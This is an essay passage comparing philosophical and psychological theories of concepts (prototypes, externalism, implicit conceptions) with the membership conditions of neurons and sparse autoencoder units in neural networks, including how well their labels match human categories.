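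The distinction explains the results for numbers very well, because everyone can state the core of "even number". It is less helpful with "furniture", because nobody has produced a definition. A theorist can still say that "furniture" has a definition as its core, and that typicality reflects only how people recognise chairs and tables, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that definitional cores bring back most of the problems of the classical theory. Armstrong and colleagues do not make this claim about "furniture". They conclude that lists of defining or typical features are too simple to describe mental categories in general.

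### The "pet fish" problem

Fodor objected that prototypes don't combine as concepts do. People can understand any number of new phrases, presumably by combining the concepts the words express. Definitions would make this easy, because a pet fish would be anything that meets the definitions of both "pet" and "fish".

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981 that prototypes make it much harder. A guppy is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. One way to combine graded categories comes from the theory of fuzzy sets, in which things belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. The degree to which something is a pet fish is then the smaller of two numbers:

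pet fish(*x*) = min(pet(*x*), fish(*x*))

If a guppy scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, it can't score more than 0.5 as a pet fish, although most people would put it close to 1.

Choosing a different formula may not solve the problem. Fodor and Ernest Lepore point out that the prototypical pet is like a cat or dog, and the prototypical fish is something like a trout. Pet fish are typically small and brightly coloured, which is true of neither prototype, so nobody could work it out from the two. Other phrases, such as Fodor's "grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists", don't seem to have prototypes at all. People understand the phrase without having any idea what such grandmothers are typically like.

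Hampton replies that people begin by pooling the properties of pets and fish. They drop the ones that conflict, such as being warm and cuddly, which fish can't be, and being eaten, which pets aren't. They then add anything they remember about actual pet fish, such as their colours. Hampton also found that people don't combine categories very logically. For example, they accept chess as a sport that is a game, but not as a sport.

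The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that prototypes must be able to combine, but don't have to do so every time. Someone who has seen pet fish can remember what they look like. She has to combine the prototypes for "pet" and "fish" only when the phrase is new to her, and then she may well get the colour wrong.

These replies explain how people come to expect a pet fish to be orange, but they are less convincing about what the phrase applies to. A large grey catfish in someone's pond is a pet fish if the owner keeps it as a pet, and a person who had never heard of keeping fish could work this out. The chess example doesn't help much, because people may be using "sport" more loosely in one question than in the other. The problem is a good reason to doubt that a concept is only a prototype, but not that people have prototypes and use them.

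### How people sort unfamiliar things

If family resemblance is a natural way to think, people should use it when they make up their own categories. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, expected to find this but at first did not.

Researchers drew ten cartoon animals that varied in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length, with two possibilities for each. Two of the animals were opposites, differing in all four properties, and each of the other eight differed from one of these two in a single property. People had to divide the animals into two groups of five in whatever way seemed natural. They could put each animal with the opposite it resembled more, or sort by one property, such as the number of legs.

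Everyone in the first experiment sorted the animals by a single property, although grouping them by overall resemblance makes the groups more distinct. When the animals are grouped by overall resemblance, the number of properties an animal shares with each of the four others in its group adds up to 9.6 on average, compared with 6.4 for the five animals in the other group. Sorting by a single property gives a smaller gap, with averages of 9.2 and 7.2.

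Medin and colleagues then tried to encourage sorting by overall resemblance. They added more properties, gave every animal its own version of each property, replaced the animals with descriptions of people's personalities, and had some participants sort from memory. Only two of 92 people sorted by overall resemblance. The researchers had told 32 of them to use all the properties, but all 32 used only one property.

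In another experiment, each property had three possible values, so that no property would divide the animals neatly in two. Fourteen of 41 people still sorted by one property, for example by looking for tiny differences between medium-length tails.

People sorted items differently when they could see why the properties went together. In one test, people sorted lists of symptoms in which two pairs of symptoms always occurred together. Of 38 people, 21 sorted by the pair whose symptoms were easier to connect, such as dizziness and earache, and only seven by the other pair. When descriptions of people used various words suggesting introversion or extroversion, ten out of 14 participants sorted by overall resemblance. When participants heard that half of a set of cartoon animals could fly, nine out of 24 sorted by overall resemblance, and they explained their choices by mentioning characteristics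 that would help an animal to fly.

Medin and colleagues conclude that categories with a family resemblance structure may be coherent because something deeper connects their members' properties. For example, the wings, feathers and hollow bones of birds are all adaptations for flight. On this view, the core of a concept is linked to the properties people use to recognise its instances, because it often explains why the instances have them.

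If a researcher labelling an unfamiliar feature behaves like the participants in these experiments, she will tend to settle on one noticeable property, even if the feature responds to a combination of several. She is more likely to notice the combination if she already knows a theme that connects its parts. A label that names one property is therefore weak evidence that the feature responds to only one, especially when the feature doesn't correspond to anything familiar.

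Sorting differs somewhat from labelling, because the participants could create any categories they liked, whereas a feature's activations are already fixed. Medin and colleagues mention a closer parallel, a 1980 study by Martin and Caramazza in which people had to learn categories with a family resemblance structure. The learners tried to do so by forming explicit hypotheses, often about a single property. Ahn and Medin (1989), in *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, likewise propose that people begin by looking for a defining feature.

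People don't always look for a single property shared by all members of a category. Deborah Kemler-Nelson found that adults classified new items by overall similarity if she had encouraged them not to be analytic while learning. But writing a label is an analytic task, so a human labeller is probably more like the people who used one property. None of these studies tested language models, but labelling instructions that ask for a single common property would make the models more likely to look for one too.

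### Remembered examples, theories and a skunk

Some psychologists think that people remember particular members of a category, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, instead of storing a summary of it. On this exemplar account, people classify new things by how similar they are to the remembered members. This can explain typicality as well as prototypes do, because a typical item resembles many remembered examples. Remembered examples also contain information that a list of typical properties would lose, for instance that wooden spoons tend to be larger than metal ones.

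Both accounts rely on similarity, but Frank Keil's experiments show that children sometimes categorize by something else. Keil described an animal that was born a skunk but had come to look and behave like a cat. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children reliably say that the animal is still a skunk, even though it is much more similar to a typical cat, or to the cats they remember.

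According to the theory account, people classify things partly by their beliefs about causes. For example, they assume that skunks share some hidden property that makes them look and behave as they do, and that changing an animal's appearance doesn't change this property. Most people don't know what the property is, so they aren't applying a definition in the usual sense.

Children do come to prefer something like a definition for some words. In a 1984 study by Keil and Batterman, which Medin and colleagues describe, kindergartners agreed that a warm place with palm trees and girls with flowers in their hair was an island, even though the description ruled this out. Fourth graders preferred a description of a place with water on every side and none of these features.

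It is hard to explain how two people can share a concept if the theory account is right. If a person's concept of a skunk depends on their whole theory of skunks, then a zoologist and a child have different concepts, and it's unclear how they could disagree about the same animal.

Most researchers now accept that people use prototypes, remembered examples and theories, and may use different ones for the same category on different occasions. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that these are too unlike one another for "concept" to name a single kind of thing, and that psychologists should stop using the word. His *Précis of Doing without Concepts* describes the study of concepts as in disarray. His critics reply that his standard for a kind is too strict and would rule out legitimate kinds in other sciences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science keeps the word by separating a concept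 from the information people use when applying it.

The finding behind this dispute makes it harder to say what condition people use, whichever side is right about the word. Someone may decide that an animal is a skunk by its stripes when she sees it crossing the road, but by its parents when she stops to think about Keil's story. She would then have no single condition that she applies every time, unlike a unit in a trained network.

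## Can a membership condition exist that no one can put into words?

Someone who recognises a skunk by its stripes one day and by its parents the next has no single test for skunks. There may still be a fact about which animals are skunks that doesn't depend on the test she uses. Several philosophers have defended membership conditions in this way. They accept that people struggle to state definitions but deny that this is much evidence about what determines whether a word applies.

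### Water and gold

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans isn't H2O. The liquid has a long and complicated formula, abbreviated XYZ, but nobody could tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew what the local liquid was made of. Oscar, an English speaker on Earth, had an exact duplicate on Twin Earth with the same beliefs and feelings. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applied to H2O, and his duplicate's to XYZ. If a spaceship had brought some XYZ to Earth in 1750, Oscar might have called it water, and he would have been wrong, although nobody could have shown this for about fifty years.

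If Putnam is right, nothing in Oscar's mind determined what his word applied to. Putnam starts from how people teach such words, for example by pointing to a glass and saying, "This liquid is called water." Something is then water if and only if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass, provided that the glass contains what other speakers usually call water. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of scientific work, so the condition applied long before anyone could state it.

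Saul Kripke had developed similar ideas independently in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*. He imagines that gold is really blue and only looks yellow because the air around gold mines causes an optical illusion. If this were discovered, newspapers would announce that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there is no gold. Conversely, iron pyrites, or fool's gold, has the properties by which people first identified gold but isn't gold. According to Kripke, something is gold because it is the element with atomic number 79, and this was so before anyone had heard of atomic numbers.

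Kripke applies the same reasoning to tigers. Explorers might have been wrong about the stripes, the four legs and the diet, and a reptile might have had all the outward features of a tiger. He concludes that having most of the properties people use to identify tigers is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a tiger. This directly challenges any theory on which something belongs to a category because it has enough of the typical properties.

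Putnam's other examples involve experts. He says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly alike, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms. He explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is gold. The rest can use the word "gold" because they can rely on those few. In these cases somebody can state the condition, even if most speakers can't, so water in 1750 is a better example of a condition that no one could put into words.

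These ideas are widely accepted. The New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sarah Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now." Externalism is the view that what people mean depends partly on the world outside their heads. But the argument relies on judgements about imaginary cases, and not everyone shares such judgements. In a related example about names, Kripke imagined that the logician Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from another man. Kripke thought it obvious that "Gödel" would still refer to the thief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work from 2004 by Machery and colleagues on whether everyone shares this judgement.

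Another difficulty is that pointing at a glass of water doesn't settle what counts as "the same liquid." Putnam says two liquids are the same if they share the important physical properties, but which properties are important may depend on who is asking. Tea is nearly all H2O, but nobody calls it water. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, would kill a person who drank nothing else, but some chemists count it as water for some purposes.

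The samples may also turn out to have no common nature. Jewellers use the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Kripke allows for this, saying that if tigers had turned out to fall into two unrelated groups, there would have been two kinds of tigers. So a hidden membership condition exists only if the samples share a nature, as samples of gold do. The example of gold therefore shows that a condition can exist unstated, but not that every noun has one.

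### What makes something a bird and how people tell

Georges Rey used this kind of argument against the psychologists in *Concepts and stereotypes* (1983). He charged that prototype research confuses what makes something a member of a category with how people tell that it is one. For example, people are slower to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. This finding is about how people recognize birds, and it doesn't show that penguins are birds to a lesser degree or that nothing settles which animals are birds.

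According to Middlebury's *What is the meaning of "meaning"?*, Putnam held that the meaning of most words has one component outside the head, the things the word applies to, and another inside it, which he called the stereotype. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes, but an albino tiger is still a tiger. In a later entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rey describes "two-factor theories" that divide concepts similarly. In these theories, the internal factor may help explain what people think and do, and the external factor determines what the concept applies to.

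The experiment with even numbers supports Rey, but it shows only that typicality ratings can't rule out a membership condition, not that one exists. Biologists can supply independent evidence of a condition for birds, but nobody has supplied any for furniture.

Anyone who uses this separation to defend the classical theory also gives up the theory's unified account of concepts. If birds are birds because of their ancestry, and most people know nothing about that ancestry, then it can't explain why people hesitate over whether penguins are birds. Psychologists would still need prototypes, remembered examples or something else to explain the hesitation.

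### Conditions that people follow without knowing them

Another reply is that the condition is in the thinker's mind, but the thinker cannot state it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Christopher Peacocke and Frank Jackson among the few contemporary philosophers who hold some qualified version of the classical theory, and both can be read as replying this way.

Peacocke relies on the idea of tacit knowledge, which linguists and philosophers had already used to explain how people speak. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, Ruth, an English speaker, can tell you that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois. If she also knows the rules that give English sentences their meanings, she knows them only tacitly, because she can't say what they are. Peacocke thinks people have similar knowledge of what their concepts apply to, which he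 calls an implicit conception. In one of his examples, Newton and Leibniz worked successfully with limits, the values that a series of numbers approaches, but mathematicians didn't produce a satisfactory definition of a limit until the nineteenth century. Peacocke argues that the two men had an implicit conception of a limit, which later mathematicians made explicit.

Tacit knowledge would explain more than correct use. People can sometimes see that a principle is right even though they have never considered it before and it doesn't follow from anything they had explicitly accepted. Peacocke thinks we need tacit knowledge to make sense of this ability, according to Witmer's (2009) review of his book *Truly Understood*.

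Some of what a thinker knows in having a concept doesn't amount to a definition even when a philosopher writes it down. For the concept "oval", Peacocke proposes that she knows the condition that a thing is oval if it has the same shape as things of *this* sort, where "this" stands for her ability to recognise oval things by sight. As with Putnam's condition for water, the sentence is incomplete without a sample or someone who can recognise one.

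Witmer mainly worries that the account presupposes what it should explain. Peacocke once hoped to say what having a concept consists in without assuming that the thinker already has it. He has given this up, because a person who tacitly knows what a limit is must already have the concept of a limit. Peacocke replies that such an account can still make testable claims. Anyone who has the concept can use her own understanding to work out what a person with that implicit conception ought to conclude, then check whether people do conclude it.

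*Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) also calls the account circular, and doubts that implicit conceptions are psychologically real. The second objection matters more to whether unstated conditions exist, because there may be nothing behind people's judgements except a set of habits. Josefa Toribio takes a similar view in *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions* (1998), identifying an implicit conception with the practical inferences that lead people to respond as they do. If she is right, a philosopher who writes down an implicit conception is summarising a practice, and the summary can't settle cases that the practice leaves open.

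The example of limits favours Peacocke because mathematicians eventually agreed on the definition. But they may have improved on what Newton and Leibniz had in mind rather than simply uncovering it. Wittgenstein would have called the result a different but related concept, as he did with a concept of "game" that had been given a sharp boundary.

People don't sort cases into knowledge and non-knowledge, or bargains into fair and unfair, at random. Jackson infers that their judgements must follow some pattern, and thinks that the job of conceptual analysis is to describe it. Speakers can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones before anyone has written a grammar, and in the same way they can judge whether something is a case of knowledge before anyone has defined the word. When Gettier published his counterexamples to the accepted definition of knowledge, most philosophers agreed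 at once that these were not cases of knowledge. On Jackson's view, they could hardly have agreed unless they were already following a pattern that the definition had failed to capture.

Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and conceptual analysis*, deny that Jackson's kind of analysis explains how people categorise things or understand language, although they think the intuitions it uses may still be valuable. Agreement in people's judgements does not establish that there is a definition behind them. If people use a prototype on some occasions and a theory on others, their judgements will show a pattern, but the shortest accurate description of it might be very long and might not mention any condition that a thinker follows.

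Patterns are also too easy to find. Any finite list of yes and no answers fits many different rules that disagree about cases nobody has considered. Two rules for "game" could agree about every game known in 1900 but disagree about video games, and the judgements people had made by then would fit both equally well. Jackson can say that people's dispositions to judge new cases would decide between the rules. This works when the dispositions are steady and shared, as they mostly were for video games, but not for bookends, if someone who counts them as furniture this week may not do so next month.

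### Chairs, games and money

Hidden natures and experts don't help much with tools. Putnam himself gives "chair" as a word that involves no division of linguistic labour. Laboratory tests couldn't settle whether a beanbag is a chair, because chairs have no common material or structure to discover. In a longer 1975 paper, Putnam argued that pencils could turn out to be organisms, and that we could be wrong to think people make them. This suggests that "pencils are artefacts" isn't true by definition, but it doesn't supply a condition that all pencils meet.

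Hampton proposes a similar division among everyday concepts. Many seem to depend on similarity, but he thinks natural kinds, kinds that people believe to have a hidden essence, abstract concepts, and logical and mathematical concepts may work differently. Most of Putnam's and Kripke's examples are natural kinds, and Peacocke's best example is mathematical. "Furniture" and "vehicle", which Rosch and Mervis studied, depend on similarity.

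Experts can settle membership in only some social kinds. A statute can state who counts as married or which coins are legal tender, and lawyers can then judge particular cases, as metallurgists do for gold. But these conditions are already in words. No authority decides what counts as a party or a friendship, and neither has an underlying substance to examine. The same is true of games, except for the few sports whose governing bodies write their rules.

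Peacocke's and Jackson's replies could in principle cover all of these, because they require only that people's judgements follow some condition. It is reasonable to think that a partial condition exists for games, which includes chess, excludes tax returns, and leaves some cases open. Philosophers still dispute whether anything settles the remaining cases, and people who have used the word "game" all their lives may be no better able to answer that question.

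### The activation rule

For a unit in a network, by contrast, anyone with the weights can calculate whether it is active in every case. Under the neuron's rule, *a*(*x*) = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*), the unit is active when *w*·*x* + *b* is above zero. If a unit has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1, and *b* is −1, it is active exactly when 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1 is above zero. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 0.5, so the unit is active. Inputs of 1 and 1 give exactly zero, so it isn't. On a graph of the two inputs, the active cases fill one side of a straight line, and cases on the line are inactive. Computers round their arithmetic, so two machines might disagree about a case extremely close to the line, but each would give a definite answer.

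This exact membership condition covers every possible input, including ones that nobody will ever try. It also covers cases like a vanishing chair, where a person may have no answer ready.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which sets of inputs such a rule can pick out. When each input consists of more than two numbers, the line becomes a flat boundary in a higher-dimensional space, and one unit can pick out a set only if such a boundary can separate the set from all other inputs. If other inputs surround the set, no single unit can do this. Several units together sometimes can, because each can cut off the surrounding inputs on one side. A unit therefore always has an exact condition, but that condition may not match anything a person would want to name.

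The original sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use a rule of this form. Many newer ones, called Top-K SAEs, compute a score *w*·*x* + *b* for each unit and select the *k* highest, with a fixed order for breaking ties. A unit is active if and only if its score is among those *k* and above zero. Otherwise, its activation is set to zero.

For example, let *k* be 2 and let a unit score 1.5. The unit is inactive if the two highest scores among the other units are 3.0 and 2.0, but active if they are 3.0 and 0.4, even though its own score is the same. Zhang and colleagues call this effect rank interference and note that the inputs that activate a Top-K unit may form several separate regions.

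In a Top-K SAE with 32,000 units, the condition for one unit to be active is still exact, but it depends on the scores of the other 31,999 units as well as the unit's own. A researcher who looks only at the unit's own weights will therefore sometimes expect it to be active when it isn't.

### A unit with no necessary property

An exact rule can produce something like a family resemblance. Suppose a unit receives five yes-or-no properties of a message: whether it gives a date, names a place, mentions food, names a host, and asks for a reply. Each property counts as 1 if the message has it and 0 if not. Every weight is 1, and *b* is −2.5.

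| Properties present | Number of combinations | *w*·*x* + *b* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The unit is active whenever a message has at least three of the properties. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 of them activate it. None of the five properties is necessary. A message with no date still activates the unit if it names a place and a host and asks for a reply. No single property or pair of properties is sufficient.

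"At least three of the five" is a short, exact verbal definition, but it depends on counting. Without counting, a researcher would have to list all ten ways of choosing three properties from five, starting with "date, place and food, or date, place and host". She couldn't leave any out, because a message with only a date, a place and food fits none of the other nine. She also couldn't merge two of them into one broader combination. Merging the two above, for example, would leave only date and place as requirements, and a message with only those two doesn't activate the unit.

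Such lists quickly become unmanageable. The list for a rule that required at least 11 of 21 properties would have 352,716 entries. If the properties have unequal weights, the shortcut is lost as well, because counting the properties present is no longer enough.

The activation rises from 0.5 to 2.5 as a message gains more of the properties, much as items are rated more typical when they share more attributes with the rest of their category. Apart from the exact treatment of ties, the rule is Hampton's threshold model with a cut-off of 2.5, and the activation measures how far a message is above the cut-off. People can tell a near miss from a hopeless case, but the unit's activation is zero whether a message has two of the properties or none. These two cases do have different scores before negative values are set to zero.

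The unit has a sharp boundary even though its activation is graded, so a researcher can't infer from varying activation strengths that a feature has vague membership. Rey made a similar point about people.

In this example, the strongest activation comes from a message with all five properties, so a labeller who saw only the strongest cases might require all five. If every combination is equally common, that label has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/16. The label "gives a date" does better, with precision and recall both about 0.69, because it fits 16 combinations and 11 of them are among the 16 that activate the unit. A labeller who settled on one noticeable property, as most people did when sorting cartoon animals, would therefore be right about two times in three. The more appealing label "party invitations" is also inaccurate, because a dentist's reminder that gives a date, names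 the surgery and asks for a reply activates the unit too.

### What the formula does not supply

This example was easy to describe because its inputs already had names, which the inputs in a real model lack. Bricken and colleagues' SAE takes its inputs from 512 neurons, so the rule for each of its units has 512 weights and a constant. One of those neurons might be polysemantic. Reading the rule aloud would mean saying that the unit is active when some amount of that neuron's activation, minus some amount of another's, plus 510 more such terms, exceeds a certain total.

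She could go back a step and replace each neuron with its own rule. The inputs to that rule are more unnamed numbers, from earlier in the network. If she continued back to the tokens of the text, which do have names, she would have a complete and exact condition for activating the unit, but she would also have copied out a large part of the model. That condition would be useless as a feature label, because the reader would have to run the calculation to find out what it covers.

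A chemist who says that water is H2O makes a short statement, and she can explain what hydrogen and oxygen are and test for each without mentioning water. The 217th number in a list of activations has no comparable meaning of its own, unless researchers can find one.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of names by treating a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs that activate a unit then form a concept whether or not any human language has a word for it, and a unit is polysemantic only relative to the concepts that people have words for. This makes it convenient to compare units with human categories, but it can't distinguish "three-angled" from "three-sided", because both describe the same set of shapes.

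In one respect, the activation rule is more like the way people recognise gold than like the condition for being gold. A person who calls a lump of pyrites gold has made a mistake. If a feature labelled "gold" is active on a description of pyrites, the feature may be misleading, but the rule correctly includes the description among the activating inputs. The rule determines only when the unit is active. To find out what, if anything, the activity represents in the world, a researcher needs evidence from outside the formula.

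If a label must state when its feature is active, the relevant membership condition is the rule that determines when the feature is active. That rule's existence isn't in doubt, as it is for games. A unit that nobody can label accurately therefore still has a membership condition, even though it lacks a verbal definition.

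## How closely do machine features match human categories?

A unit's membership condition defines a set of inputs, which researchers can compare with a human category even if nobody has managed to label the unit. Zhang and colleagues do this for several models.

### Detection, separation and approximation

One of their datasets contains photographs of ten kinds of thing, including chain saws and tench, a freshwater fish. A unit detects tench if it is active on every picture of a tench. This is easy, since a unit that is active on every picture also detects tench. To separate tench, the unit must also be inactive on all the other pictures in the collection. To approximate tench, it must also correctly distinguish tench from other things in inputs outside the collection. If tench are the only fish in the collection, a unit that responds to fish in general separates tench but doesn't approximate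 them.

Huang and colleagues' strict test of a label covers a finite collection of inputs, so it requires only separation within that collection. A label could pass the test and still be wrong about inputs unlike any in the collection.

A group of units can identify a category better than a single unit if an input must activate every unit in the group. In one SAE, a single unit matched tench with an F1 of 0.446, and a group of five reached 0.768. The gain was smaller for sentences from one-star reviews, where F1 rose from 0.541 with one unit to 0.590 with three. Some of the mismatch between units and categories therefore comes from expecting one unit for each category. Groups matter less in Top-K SAEs. Across both designs, 12 of the 15 categories got their best score from a single Top-K unit, perhaps because competition with other units stops it from activating on inputs that would activate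 it based on its own weights alone.

### A unit for the letter b

The categories "fish" and "restaurant review" have unclear cases, but "starts with b" has a definition and an exact boundary. If units fail to match this category, the vagueness of human concepts can't explain the mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues took 168,964 tokens made only of English letters from the vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's smaller language models. They put each token after two examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", recorded the model's activity partway through the network, and passed it to 36 SAEs. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 units each, and differed in design and in how many units were active at a time.

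For each letter, the researchers looked for units that were active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with it, and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They counted that unit as a close match if at least 70 per cent of the tokens that activated it started with the letter. A unit could therefore count as a close match even if it missed 30 per cent of the tokens starting with the letter and 30 per cent of the tokens that activated it started with something else.

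Only 5 per cent of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter met even this standard. In another 55 per cent, the unit was active on almost every token that started with the letter, but also on many others, which made its set 2.7 times as large as the letter's. In most of the remaining cases, the unit also covered a second letter, or no suitable unit existed. Choosing the unit with the highest F1 instead did not change the 5 per cent figure.

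A unit for b was also active on some tokens that do not start with b, such as "getBean" and "listBox", two names from computer code. Every letter's unit was active on 25 to 90 per cent of tokens with that letter in second place but not first, compared with 3 to 27 per cent of tokens with it in neither place. The researchers conclude that such a unit responds roughly to "the letter near the start".

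The researchers' own examples don't fit this description very well. The b in "getBean" is the fourth letter and the b in "listBox" the fifth, although each begins a new word inside the token. No simple description fitted. They tried "starts with the letter", "contains the letter", and having the letter among the first two or the first three. Across the whole vocabulary, each had a typical F1 between 0.55 and 0.65, as did the labels a language model wrote.

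### Why a held-out test can miss this

To get those labels, the researchers showed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 30 tokens that activated a unit and 30 that did not, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. They then gave the model only the rule and had it pick out matching tokens from a sample that had not been used to write the rule. A rule for b scored 0.93 on this test, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

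Testing a rule on held-out tokens helps show whether it fits only the examples it came from. It doesn't correct for a sample with the wrong proportions, and this sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, however common the group was in the vocabulary. If one token in 20 activates a unit, and a rule accepts 90 per cent of those tokens and 10 per cent of the rest, about two-thirds of the tokens it accepts don't activate the unit.

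| | Tokens that activate the unit | Other tokens | Accepted correctly | Accepted wrongly | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whole vocabulary | 500 | 9,500 | 450 | 950 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The rule recognises each kind of token equally well in both rows, but the vocabulary contains so many other tokens that the rule's mistakes about them outnumber its successes. OpenAI's choice of passages had a similar effect in 2023.

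A balanced sample can also favour the wrong label. On such a sample, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56, although neither was clearly better on the whole vocabulary. Someone who picked labels by their held-out scores would choose the broader one.

### Is the cat-and-car neuron really mixed?

A unit that matches no familiar category may still respond to something coherent. Zhang and colleagues call a unit mixed only in relation to the words people already have. Hewitt and colleagues (2025) have proposed coining new words for concepts that only machines have.

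The point about vocabulary is correct but proves less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues count any collection of inputs as a concept, including Korean text together with HTTP requests. A new word for that collection wouldn't help a reader who had to learn its two halves separately. It matters more whether the inputs share a pattern that would let the reader predict new cases.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that machine features usually match human categories. He helped find the circuit in Inception v1 that introduced the idea of superposition, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He also now believes that the neuron in that network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is responding to a V shape they have in common, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models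 may be easier to understand* (2026).

If his reading is right, other V shapes should activate the neuron, and cats and cars without the V should not. If only cats and cars activate it, the V is just one of many similarities that people can find between any two things, as Wittgenstein's critics pointed out about games and wars.

Cammarata explains other mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new responses during training that grow out of its old ones. One neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing obvious in common, but "diy" connects them, much as solitaire connects tennis with playing with dolls. If this is how neurons typically develop, their responses are not arbitrary, but a label that names a single common property will still be wrong about some of those responses.

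In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent had one main job. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He says the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how far into the weak activations one looks.

The contrary view is that many neurons respond to unrelated things because the network has more features to represent than neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in very small networks. They also wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to correspond to clean features.

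Cammarata has some evidence from vision networks against the idea that a shortage of room makes networks combine unrelated things. He trained improved versions of Inception v1 that varied 300-fold in size. If the idea were right, the smallest networks should have had the most mixed neurons. He found that they had broader neurons instead, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds.

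Evidence on the other side comes from the original Inception v1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to its early layers and found that they could split some polysemantic neurons into more coherent parts. The SAEs also revealed curve detectors that were missing from the individual neurons, as we would expect if the network represented more properties than any one neuron shows. But splitting alone doesn't prove that a neuron was mixed, because a large enough SAE can also divide a coherent category into smaller ones.

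More recent work on language models mostly favours Cammarata. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to his essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in one Qwen model have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, though they say some are genuinely polysemantic. Using their labels, a language model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This figure needs the same caution as the held-out scores. If the language model were wrong about 5 per cent of each kind of passage, and one passage in 100 activated the neuron, only about a sixth of the passages it picked out would actually activate the neuron.

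These results also concern strong activations. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the parts they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that a label need not cover weak activations. Weak activations may matter more in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same rise in error, and found that the Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5 and 37.9 per cent of their neurons on each token.

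*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic label based on the neuron's inputs does not mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons have a single meaning.

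Some researchers remain unpersuaded by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton objects mainly to optimism about whole networks. Cammarata could be right that most neurons respond to something coherent even if nobody understands how a billion of them work together.

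### Robins, penguins and yellow shovels

A model as a whole may group things as people do even if its neurons and SAE units have unfamiliar membership conditions. Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this with everyday categories and typicality ratings from psychology, including those from Rosch's experiments and McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 study. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) describe Shani and colleagues' method and repeat it with SAE units.

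A model represents each word as a list of numbers. When Shani and colleagues grouped words with similar lists, the groups broadly matched human categories. They then ranked the members of each category by similarity to the category's name. If these rankings matched people's sense of typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rankings agreed only weakly with people's ratings of how typical each member was.

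Bolik and colleagues asked whether SAE units would do better, since researchers designed SAEs to make a model's activity easier to interpret. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which units were active on it. The similarity of two words was then

(units active on both words) ÷ (units active on at least one)

If "bird" activates 50 units and "robin" activates 40, with 30 in common, their similarity is the 30 shared units divided by the 60 that are active for either word, or 0.5. The main results are for a very small model with 270 million parameters. The sets of active units were no better than the model's original numbers at recovering human categories, and they had essentially no correlation with typicality. They followed the model's own similarities more closely than they followed human judgements.

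This is fairly good evidence that SAEs don't uncover a hidden human-like order in the model, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent typicality. A person rating robins is answering a question about birds, while these measurements compare the model's activity on two words in bare sentences. Counting active units also gives the same weight to a strongly active unit for birds and a barely active one for singular nouns.

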